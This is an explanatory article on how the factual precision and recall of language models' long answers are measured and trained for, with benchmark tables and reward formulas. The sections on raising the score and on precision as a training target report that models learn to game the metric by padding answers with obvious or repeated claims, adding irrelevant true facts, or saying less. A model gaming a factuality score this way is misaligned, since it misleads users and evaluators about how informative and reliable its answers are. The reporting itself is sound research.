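Liu and colleagues, who developed the VeriFact extractor, also built FactRBench, a set of 1,096 questions with reference facts. They took 649 questions from FactBench, which contains real requests to language models, and 447 from four moderated Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. They left out questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because no list of reference facts could be complete.

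For the Reddit questions, the reference facts come from human answers with more than 35 upvotes, about three per question. The FactBench questions had no human answers, so the researchers collected one answer each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The reference facts are the claims in those answers that web evidence supported, about 71 per answer, or roughly 285 per question.

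They then tested twelve models from 2023 to 2025, including the four that had supplied reference facts (marked with an asterisk).

| Model | Precision, all questions | Recall, all questions | Recall, FactBench (lists from models) | Recall, Reddit (lists from people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o* | 83.3% | 52.4% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash* | 83.0% | 49.0% | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | 80.1% | 47.6% | 69.4% | 15.9% |
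| Mistral 123B | 82.2% | 46.6% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B* | 76.5% | 46.1% | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1% | 44.6% | 64.1% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8% | 44.1% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 80.3% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 8B | 75.1% | 40.3% | 58.7% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.9% | 40.2% | 58.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% | 37.3% | 54.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% |

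GPT-4o's recall was 52.4 percent overall, but 77.1 percent on FactBench and 16.5 percent on Reddit. Its precision was similar on both, at 85.1 and 80.7 percent. The difference in recall therefore probably reflects the lists of reference facts more than what GPT-4o knew about the topics.

Liu and colleagues warn that the FactBench recall of the four supplying models may be too high, because some of the reference facts came from their own answers. We can estimate the effect. GPT-4o supplied about a quarter of the facts. If the researchers graded the same answer that they had used for the list, GPT-4o got that quarter automatically. Its recall *r* on the other models' facts then follows from

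$$0.25 + 0.75\,r = 0.771$$

which gives about 69.5 percent. The same calculation gives about 61 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 60 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o would still be slightly ahead of Mistral 123B, which supplied no facts and scored 67.3 percent, but the other three would fall behind it. The correction would be smaller if the researchers generated new answers for the test, since a new answer wouldn't repeat every fact in the old one.

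The calculation also can't correct for similarity between models. Language models learn from similar text and tend to mention similar things, so even a model that supplied none of the reference facts may score higher against a list from other models than against one from people.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall on Reddit to the greater diversity of human answers. The lists are also long, with roughly 125 to 180 facts per question, more than most answers could cover. The range is wide because the paper's text gives 64 reference facts per human answer, while a table gives 44 out of 64 extracted claims. It is unclear whether the claims that failed the check, almost a third of the total, stayed on the lists. If they did, models lost recall for not repeating unsupported claims. But even if they stayed and GPT-4o repeated none of them, its recall of the remaining facts would be only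 about 24 percent.

An answer can contain no errors and still omit what the question asked for. Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States, even though official documents were in English. (An executive order made English the official language in March 2025.) It replied that English was the de facto language and that the country had no official language at the federal level. The answer had 100 percent precision but 33.7 percent recall. It confirmed the question's premise without explaining it. The reference facts included two reasons: an official language could seem exclusionary in a nation of immigrants, and there was political resistance over discrimination and civil rights.

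The 33.7 percent figure overstates how much this answer covers. The exact figure is 33.72 percent, which requires a list of at least 86 facts, with at least 29 covered. The answer as printed is a single sentence, so many of those covered facts must repeat the same few points. Such repeats give extra weight to points that several source answers mention, so an answer can score a third of the total without addressing the question.

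### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues build their lists from retrieved documents. They extract facts from each passage, group near-duplicates and keep one fact from each group. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If *r* and *s* are the two ratings, the weight of a fact is

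$$w = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where α and β set the influence of each rating. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of the list:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{f \in F} w_f\,\mathbb{I}[f \text{ is covered}]}{\sum_{f \in F} w_f}$$

The editor's list for Agnes Tolland, the invented botanist, shows the effect. The ratings below are also invented, and α and β are both 1.

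| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a botanist | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Described two species of alpine moss | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Born in 1902 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Died in 1971 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Won the Harcourt Medal in 1945 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | No |
| Wrote a guide to Highland mosses | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | No |
| Studied in Edinburgh | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | No |
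| Ran a herbarium | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | No |
| Led an expedition to Iceland | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No |
| Taught at a school in Perth | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No |

The covered facts have a weight of 6.25 out of 12.25, so the biography's weighted recall is 51 percent, compared with an ordinary recall of 40 percent. Leaving out the medal lowers weighted recall six times as much as leaving out the school in Perth, which has almost no effect.

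Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and on 200 questions sampled from each of LongFact and LongForm, a varied collection of writing tasks. The table gives precision first, then unweighted recall. The precision scores are low partly because the checker used only the documents retrieved for each question.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
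| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% / 3.0% | 36.5% / 34.7% | 20.1% / 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% / 4.8% | 35.5% / 37.9% | 20.7% / 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. All six models did so on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had higher recall than precision. Averaged over the six models, LongFact recall was 37.0 percent and precision 34.9 percent.

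The length of the lists may explain part of this. The LongFact lists were the shortest, with 7.4 facts on average, and the answers made four to eight claims for every reference fact, compared with one to three on LongForm. An answer with many claims has more chances to cover each fact on a short list. Adding minor facts to a list would lower recall even if the answers and their precision stayed the same. So a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 30 percent don't show that a model is better at accuracy than at completeness.

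Recall also depends on which facts are chosen as references. The instructions for the extractor are to pick facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. A good basic answer could miss many of these facts.

Jafari and colleagues also measured recall on only the most important fact, on the five most important and on the whole list. The models covered a few highly important facts better than the full set. For the top fact, ranking by salience alone gave about the same recall as ranking by both ratings, or slightly more, while ranking by relevance alone often gave less. This suggests that models tend to include the most prominent fact about a subject even when another fact answers the question more directly. On the whole list, weighting facts by both ratings gave higher recall than weighting by salience alone, and weighting by relevance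 alone often gave the same recall as using both, or slightly more.

### Subtopics and open-ended questions

A list can also contain subtopics instead of individual facts. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, give the example of a question about the health effects of coffee. An answer could correctly describe improved alertness and possible protection against some diseases but leave out anxiety and poor sleep. Every claim would have support, yet the reader would get a misleading picture. Their method, ICAT, measures the share of subtopics that the answer covers:

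$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{subtopics addressed by at least one supported claim}}{\text{all subtopics of the question}}$$

If the four effects are the subtopics, the answer's coverage is 50 percent, no matter how many claims it makes about alertness. Unsupported claims don't count toward coverage. But the method is coarse, because a single remark that coffee can disturb sleep counts as much as a full explanation of when and why it does.

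To test ICAT, Samarinas and colleagues asked annotators which human-written subtopics the answers to 50 search queries covered. With web search as the evidence source and the same human-written subtopics, ICAT's scores correlated at 0.53 with the annotators' scores. When a model wrote the subtopics, the correlation was 0.06. The researchers think the model's lists were more complete than the human ones, and the test put those lists at a disadvantage because the annotators had judged coverage of a different list. Still, a correlation of 0.53 at best is modest support for using ICAT to grade single answers. The researchers also warn that using the same or a similar model to write the subtopics and the answers could inflate scores, as in FactRBench.

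Some questions have no fixed set of required facts or subtopics. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two good answers may list entirely different dishes. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduces GAMUT, a test that handles this with checks such as "mention at least 2 of the following". Other checks cover the order of steps in a process. The test's 1,813 questions refer to photographs, mostly from smart glasses, and each question has about 15 checks in three tiers of importance. A language model labels each check as met, partly met, missed or contradicted by the answer.

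These are the results for four of the fourteen models tested, as of August 2026.

| Model | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 12.9% | 32.6% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

In these models' answers, missing content was 6 to 15 times as common as contradicted content. Some omissions occurred because a model didn't recognise the object in the photograph. When the researchers named the object in the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score, which weights the tiers and penalises contradictions, rose from 58.7 to 73.7. The remaining gap comes mostly from incomplete answers.

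Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the first drafts of the checks, which may have helped it rank first. Human annotators revised the drafts, and the ranking stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.8 did the grading. That is good evidence against bias in the grading, but it doesn't rule out bias in the choice of facts, because both graders used the same checks.

### Do precision and recall trade off?

On FactRBench, models with higher precision also tend to have higher recall. Among the eight models that supplied no reference facts, the correlation between overall precision and recall is about 0.8. In the Mistral and Llama families, each larger model did better on both measures. A model can raise its precision by leaving out claims it is unsure of, which should lower its recall. Comparisons between models can hide this trade-off because a model that knows more can give more facts and make fewer errors.

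Jafari and colleagues found more mixed results. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and had the highest recall and the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims and had the highest precision, with recall only 2 points below Gemini's. So the longest answers were slightly more complete but much less precise. In GAMUT, the results for the two versions of Claude Opus look more like a trade-off. The newer version contradicted half as many checks as the older one but missed 6 points more.

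Varying the length of one model's answers gives better evidence. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for descriptions of different lengths. As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5 to 90.5 percent on biographies of 183 people and from 98.1 to 96.9 percent on descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses.

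Three explanations for the fall in precision were tested. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. When errors were added to the first sentence of each biography and GPT-4o continued from there, the precision of the first sentence dropped from 97.1 to 83.0 percent, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, at 91.2 percent compared with 90.8. The second was that accuracy is harder to maintain after a long text, but new passages were equally accurate however much text came before them. The results best fit the third explanation, that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. Precision fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

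The longer biographies lose little precision compared with the information they gain. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5 percent of the claims in the extra 400 words are supported, and the longer biographies contain almost five times as many supported claims as the shorter ones. Recall should also rise if the added facts are on the reference list.

The trade-off also appears when researchers remove claims. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, had Mistral-7B write biographies and estimate how likely each claim was to be true. They deleted the least certain claims until the rest reached a target precision, then trained the model on the shortened texts. When they asked the trained model for complete certainty, 23.6 percent of its biographies contained only supported claims, up from none before training. Its answers became shorter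 as the target rose. But at the same precision, the trained model generally gave somewhat more facts than the original, so training can reduce the trade-off.

In other training experiments, precision and the number of claims also moved in opposite directions. When Amatya and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B with the method of Chen and colleagues, precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reverse, where rewarding a model for making more claims lowered its accuracy.

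### When a short answer is enough

Low recall isn't always a fault. Someone who asks who Agnes Tolland was may want only one sentence, and a correct sentence could cover two of the ten facts on the editor's list. Its recall would be 20 percent, but adding the school in Perth wouldn't improve it. Recall penalizes short answers more with the FactRBench lists, which combine everything in several long answers. No short answer could score well against 285 facts unless many of them were repeats.

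The one-sentence answer about English is different, because the question asked for a reason and the answer gave none. A second sentence could have given one without covering most of the list. Similarly, a brief answer about coffee could mention both a benefit and a risk. In both cases, the fault is leaving out something that would change what the reader learns or decides, but ordinary recall would be the same if the answer had left out a minor detail instead.

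Importance tiers are one way to make that distinction. In GAMUT, an answer that meets every check in the most important tier and misses all the others scores 60 out of 100, which the designers consider roughly a pass. Those checks make up 39 percent of the list on average, so the same answer would typically score only about 39 percent on plain recall. Another option is to ask every model for answers of a fixed length, as Zhao and colleagues did, and grade them against only as many top-ranked facts as would fit.

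Both options depend on someone's judgement of what matters, and a language model often makes or drafts that judgement. The aim of keeping answers short doesn't explain most of the omissions in GAMUT, whose questions call for answers of several paragraphs. Twelve of the fourteen models scored higher on the most important tier than on the next one, consistent with Jafari and colleagues' findings, but the best score on the most important tier was only 63.9 out of 100.

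## What does a precision score reward and penalise?

Suppose a model could make 50 claims in answer to a question. Twenty of them each have a 99 percent chance of being supported by the source, another 20 each have a 90 percent chance, and the other 10 each have a 60 percent chance. The model can state all 50 or leave out those less likely to be supported.

| Claims stated | Total | Supported, on average | Unsupported, on average | Precision |
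|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 50 | 43.8 | 6.2 | 87.6% |
| The 99 and 90 percent groups | 40 | 37.8 | 2.2 | 94.5% |
| The 99 percent group | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 99.0% |

Leaving out the last 10 claims removes 6 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, and leaving out the next 20 removes 18 supported and 2 unsupported. Precision rises both times, although in the second cut the reader loses nine supported claims for every unsupported one removed.

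If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *T*, adding a claim with probability *p* of being supported changes the expected precision from *S*/*T* to (*S* + *p*)/(*T* + 1). This is an increase only if *p* is greater than *S*/*T*, the answer's current precision. A model that maximised expected precision would therefore state only the claim it was surest of.

Models can learn to answer selectively. In *Only Say What You Know*, researchers scored each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore and labelled it reliable or unreliable. To create the training data, GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. After training on such examples, Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote answers 61 percent shorter, and its average F1@K on five prompt sets rose from 67.5 to 73.1. The score fell to 44.2 with a method that made the model decline whole questions instead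 of leaving out doubtful claims. But F1@K doesn't count supported claims beyond *K*, so the result doesn't show how much correct information the shorter answers lost.

### Ways to raise the score

FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones. In the 2023 human study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the prompts and InstructGPT declined 0.5 percent. ChatGPT scored 15.8 points higher, but its lead would have been 7.7 points if each refusal had counted as zero. Scoring refusals that way, however, penalises declining as much as giving an entirely wrong answer.

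Declining to answer is good behaviour when the model would otherwise have guessed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

The more cautious model gave almost as many right answers as the other model and about a third as many wrong ones. This difference is visible in the last column, which is calculated from the others and is the equivalent of precision, but not in the share of right answers.

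A model can score higher on the questions it attempts without knowing more. Amatya and colleagues gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training with FLAME, a method for improving factuality. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent, but the number of right answers fell from 34 to 32. The trained model declined to answer more often, so it gave 37 fewer wrong answers.

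Precision also doesn't reward longer answers. In an automatic test on biographies of 500 people, Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision. But GPT-4 made 61 claims per answer and declined 12 percent of the prompts, while ChatGPT made 37 claims and declined 16 percent. For every 100 prompts, GPT-4 made about 5,400 claims and ChatGPT about 3,100. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models, both scored around 40 percent, with 17 and 46 claims per answer. Each Vicuna biography contained about 11 more supported claims than Alpaca's, and about 17 more unsupported ones.

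A model can score well on precision while making almost no claims. Of the six models that Amatya and colleagues compared on biographies, the one trained with FAITH had the highest precision, at 37.4 percent. Its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, whose precision was 35.1 percent.

A model can also raise its precision by padding an answer with claims that are almost certain to be supported. If it states all 50 claims from the first example and adds 63 obvious ones, such as that the subject was a person, its precision rises from 87.6 to 94.5 percent. Dropping its 10 least certain claims would raise precision by the same amount, but would leave an average of 2.2 unsupported claims in the answer, compared with 6.2 in the padded one.

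In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can easily learn to raise its precision score with obvious or repeated facts. They hand-wrote five biographies full of obvious statements, had Mistral-7B generate thousands more in the same style, and trained the model on the results. Its FActScore rose from 54.0 to 83.0 percent. A version trained to repeat easy facts in different words scored 78.0 percent. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2 percent with obvious statements, but only 35.4 percent with repetition, probably because repeating a fact helps only if the model gets it right in the first place.

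A model can also raise its precision score with true but irrelevant claims when it knows a related subject better than the one in the question. For example, Chen and colleagues describe an answer about Leon Wildes that consisted mostly of correct facts about immigration law.

### What lowers the score

Rare details lower precision because models get them wrong more often and checkers have more trouble finding evidence for the correct ones. If an answer has 20 true claims and the source doesn't mention 2 of them, its precision is 90 percent, and deleting those 2 would raise it to 100.

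Two of the researchers in the study by Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. So about a third of the rejected claims in this group should have been accepted. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid some correct statements because the checker tends to reject them.

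Not everything that raises precision is a trick, and not everything that lowers it is a fault.

| Behaviour | Effect on precision | When it helps the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Removes the answer from the average | When the model would mostly have guessed |
| Leaving out doubtful claims | Raises it | When the errors avoided matter more than the information lost |
| Stating a fact less exactly | Raises it | When the model doesn't know the exact version |
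| Stating the obvious or repeating a point | Raises it | Rarely |
| Adding true but irrelevant claims | Usually raises it | Rarely |
| Adding rare details | Usually lowers it | When they are right and relevant |
| Adding true claims that the source lacks | Lowers it | When they are relevant |

A precision score can't distinguish honest caution from needless vagueness. For example, a model that is unsure whether the botanist Agnes Tolland was born in 1902 or 1903 should say "in the early 1900s", while a model that knows the year should give it. If both models say "in the early 1900s", both answers would count as supported.

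### Precision as a training target

These incentives matter more when developers train a model on the score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. If a shortcut earns a high reward, the model therefore tends to use it more often.

Chen and colleagues designed a reward with three parts to block such shortcuts. For an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T*, the reward is

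$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. The third is meant to penalise answers that stray from the question, and it uses a language model to compare the answer with one from a reference model. The weights λ and μ set the influence of the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

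The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. As Amatya and colleagues point out, it also favours longer answers at equal precision. An answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.50, while an answer with 20 out of 20 scores 0.95. But this effect is too small to change the ranking in the first example, where answers with 20, 40 and 50 claims would score about 0.94, 0.92 and 0.86.

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the one with the highest precision. The model's precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The most precise of several answers is often a short one, so training on it teaches the model to write less.

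They then compared versions of the reward. The results are averages over six prompt sets, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
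| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers shorter here, since supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The win rate was lower because, as Chen and colleagues found, some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term made this worse. The model then had the highest precision in the table and far more supported claims than the original model, yet GPT-4o preferred the original's answers 63 percent of the time. Reporting detail level alongside precision would not have exposed the problem, because both numbers improved. The relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points compared with precision alone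 and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

The study had no human evaluation, so the case for the relevance term depends on GPT-4o's judgement. The term may also be too weak to stop irrelevant claims. With μ = 0.1, an answer that beats the reference earns only as much reward as it would from ten points of precision. In the training run by Amatya and colleagues, the reward was higher for biographies with more supported but irrelevant claims. That run had a tenth as many steps, so its small gain in precision neither confirms nor refutes the large gains that Chen and colleagues report.

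An alternative is to reward only answers with no detected error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer with obvious claims can't raise this reward, because they don't cancel out an error elsewhere. The reward also doesn't penalise true claims that the evidence doesn't mention, but nor does it penalise invented details that the evidence doesn't contradict.

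All-or-nothing rewards favour short answers even more strongly than precision does. If the claims in the first example were independent and the checker caught every error, an answer with the 20 safest claims would earn the reward 82 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for 40 claims and 0.06 percent for all 50. The method limits this effect by also penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

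Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this pressure in *From Refuse to Richness* with a stricter reward, which an answer lost if any sentence was unsupported or contradicted. They trained two small open models and compared the answers with checklists of the points a good answer to each question should cover.

| Model | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
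|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after training | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |

Both models became more reliable partly by saying less, and the second lost more than half of its coverage.

### Rewarding recall as well

One remedy, which Li and colleagues use in a method called KLCF, is to reward the model for covering the facts it should mention. Before training, they have the model answer each question eight times, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and unimportant claims, and the remaining supported claims become the checklist for that question. During training, the model is rewarded for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. A second reward, for truthfulness, comes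 from a small model trained on the checked claims to estimate whether a claim is true. Training requires no web search, which makes the reward about five times as fast to compute as FActScore.

The table shows how each part affected Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, and its recall figures are estimates with *K* = 32. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on LongFact.

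| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward would be the clear winner on FActScore alone, even though it nearly halved recall on LongWiki. The combined reward improved precision without reducing recall. The truthfulness reward's effect on recall depends on the prompts, since recall on LongFact was slightly higher after training than before. The win rate can also mislead. The model trained with the checklist alone won 95 percent of comparisons on LongFact although its precision there fell slightly, so the judge seems to have given more weight to fullness than to accuracy.

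A simpler reward did almost as well in another of the paper's comparisons, which started from a version of the model that had already been fine-tuned. Adding the number of claims to a FActScore reward gave an F1@64 of 0.685 on LongFact, compared with 0.692 for KLCF and 0.504 for FActScore alone, though KLCF's win rate was 9 points higher than the simpler reward's. KLCF's checklists contain only facts that the untrained model stated in at least one of its eight answers, so the method can teach a model to use its knowledge more fully but can't bring out knowledge that was missing from all eight.

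Rewarding recall alone lowers precision. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only checklist coverage, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose from 46 to 55 percent, but the share of its answers in which every sentence was supported fell from 21 to 10 percent. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance raised both measures from their original levels, coverage to 50 percent and fully supported answers to 27 percent.

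In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training on recall produced long answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical prompts, the trained model's answers beat the original model's only 10.6 percent of the time. The researchers then added a precision reward that counts a part of an answer only if it is both correct and necessary, so padding and irrelevant facts lower precision instead of raising it. The win rate rose to 68.0 percent, and the answers were shorter with similar coverage.

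### Filtering and weighting claims

Another approach keeps precision as the measure but changes which claims count. Jiang and colleagues' filter, Core, works between the extractor and the checker. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as that the person exists. Core then estimates *P*, the probability of each extracted claim given those statements, and assigns the claim a weight:

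$$w = -\log P$$

A claim that is 99 percent likely anyway gets a weight of 0.01, while a claim that is 1 percent likely gets 4.6. Core selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. This removes repetition, and a small adjustment to the weights also removes obvious claims. The checker grades only the selected claims.

With Core, the FActScore of Mistral-7B's obvious biographies fell from 83.0 to 36.2 percent, and the score of its repetitive ones fell from 78.0 to 21.9 percent. Its normal biographies lost only 4.4 points and ranked first again. The filter therefore works against the tricks it was designed for, but it can still keep surprising facts that aren't useful. The facts about immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer are neither obvious nor repetitive, so Core would need its optional relevance check to remove them.

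In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) instead sort claims by how much they matter to the question. A language model labels each claim vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether it is true. Their measure, VITAL precision, is the share of vital claims that have support.

To test it, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then change or remove the most important piece of information in each answer. One question asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The altered answer began by calling him Sioux instead of Apache, and the rest of the paragraph was unchanged.

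| Questions and measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer, VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended, FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended, VITAL precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24, mostly because VITAL precision counts fewer claims. These answers had about 22 claims, of which about 4 were vital, so one error lowers the score by 4 or 5 points when all claims count and by more than 20 when only the vital ones do. Open-ended answers had about 11 vital claims, which is why VITAL precision nearly loses its advantage there. Removing the key fact hardly changed either measure, because precision scores only the claims an answer contains, however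 they are weighted. Penalising an omission requires a recall measure, such as the weighted recall of Jafari and colleagues.

Wanner and colleagues leave open where exact weights should come from, but suggest they may depend on the topic and on what users want. *MAD-Fact* (2025) derives them from several strong models' answers, giving more weight to claims that more of the models mention. This avoids relying on a single model, but the weights reflect how commonly models state a fact, so a drug's serious side effect would get a low weight if most of the models left it out.

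### When precision alone is enough

Using precision alone is easiest to justify when a false claim does far more harm than an omission. Suppose a supported claim adds 1 point to an answer's value to the reader and an unsupported one subtracts *c* points. Stating a claim is then worthwhile if its chance of being supported is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The table applies this to the three answers from the first example.

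| Claims stated | Precision | Value at *c* = 1 | Value at *c* = 5 | Value at *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.6% | 37.6 | 12.8 | −80.2 |
| 40 | 94.5% | 35.6 | 26.8 | −6.2 |
| 20 | 99.0% | 19.6 | 18.8 | 15.8 |

Precision ranks the three answers in the right order only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a supported claim does good. That weighting is far too cautious for someone browsing the life of a botanist, but it may not be cautious enough for a nurse looking up a dose or a lawyer citing a case. A reader can often see that an answer is short and ask for more, but a false claim looks just like the true ones around it. OpenAI makes the related argument that errors are worse than abstentions and that tests should penalise confident errors more than uncertainty.

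Even in these cases, precision works best when the number of claims is roughly fixed. The padded answer with 113 claims and the selective one with 40 both score 94.5 percent, but a reader who acts on every claim would act on almost three times as many errors with the padded one. The argument also depends on omissions doing little harm. An answer that gives the right dose of a drug but leaves out a dangerous interaction can have a precision of 100 percent and still harm the patient.

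## Why does precision vary so much between topics?

The same model can look accurate or unreliable depending on what people ask it. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to grade several models on six prompt sets. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, had a precision of 75.0 percent on LongFact, 39.8 percent on biographies and 22.3 percent on FACTORY Hard, a set of detailed questions about mostly obscure subjects.

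| Prompt set | What it asks | How researchers chose the prompts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Questions about a concept or object | GPT-4 wrote them | 75.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% |
| AlpacaFact | Varied requests for facts | Researchers picked 241 of 805 real user instructions | 66.9% | 55.5% | 60.2% |
| FAVA | Questions that draw on several sources | Researchers picked 141 of 200 queries from a hallucination test | 63.0% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
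| FactBench Hard | Real requests to chatbots | A filter kept requests that often led models into errors | 62.9% | 50.1% | 53.3% |
| Biographies | The life of a named person | Researchers spread the names evenly from famous to obscure | 39.8% | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| FACTORY Hard | Detailed questions, often about obscure subjects | Researchers kept questions on which strong models did badly | 22.3% | 14.8% | 22.2% |

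The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 80 times as large as Llama 3.1 8B and scored 15 points higher on LongFact, but the two were level on FACTORY Hard. Longer answers don't explain DeepSeek-V3's 53-point drop, because its published averages imply about 57 claims per answer on LongFact, 60 on biographies and 49 on FACTORY Hard.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers selected the prompts. FactBench has 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, divided into easy, moderate and hard, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that precision declines from easy to hard. The decline is partly by design, since they used models' errors to find the prompts. The biographies had no such filter, so their low scores reflect the subject matter more.

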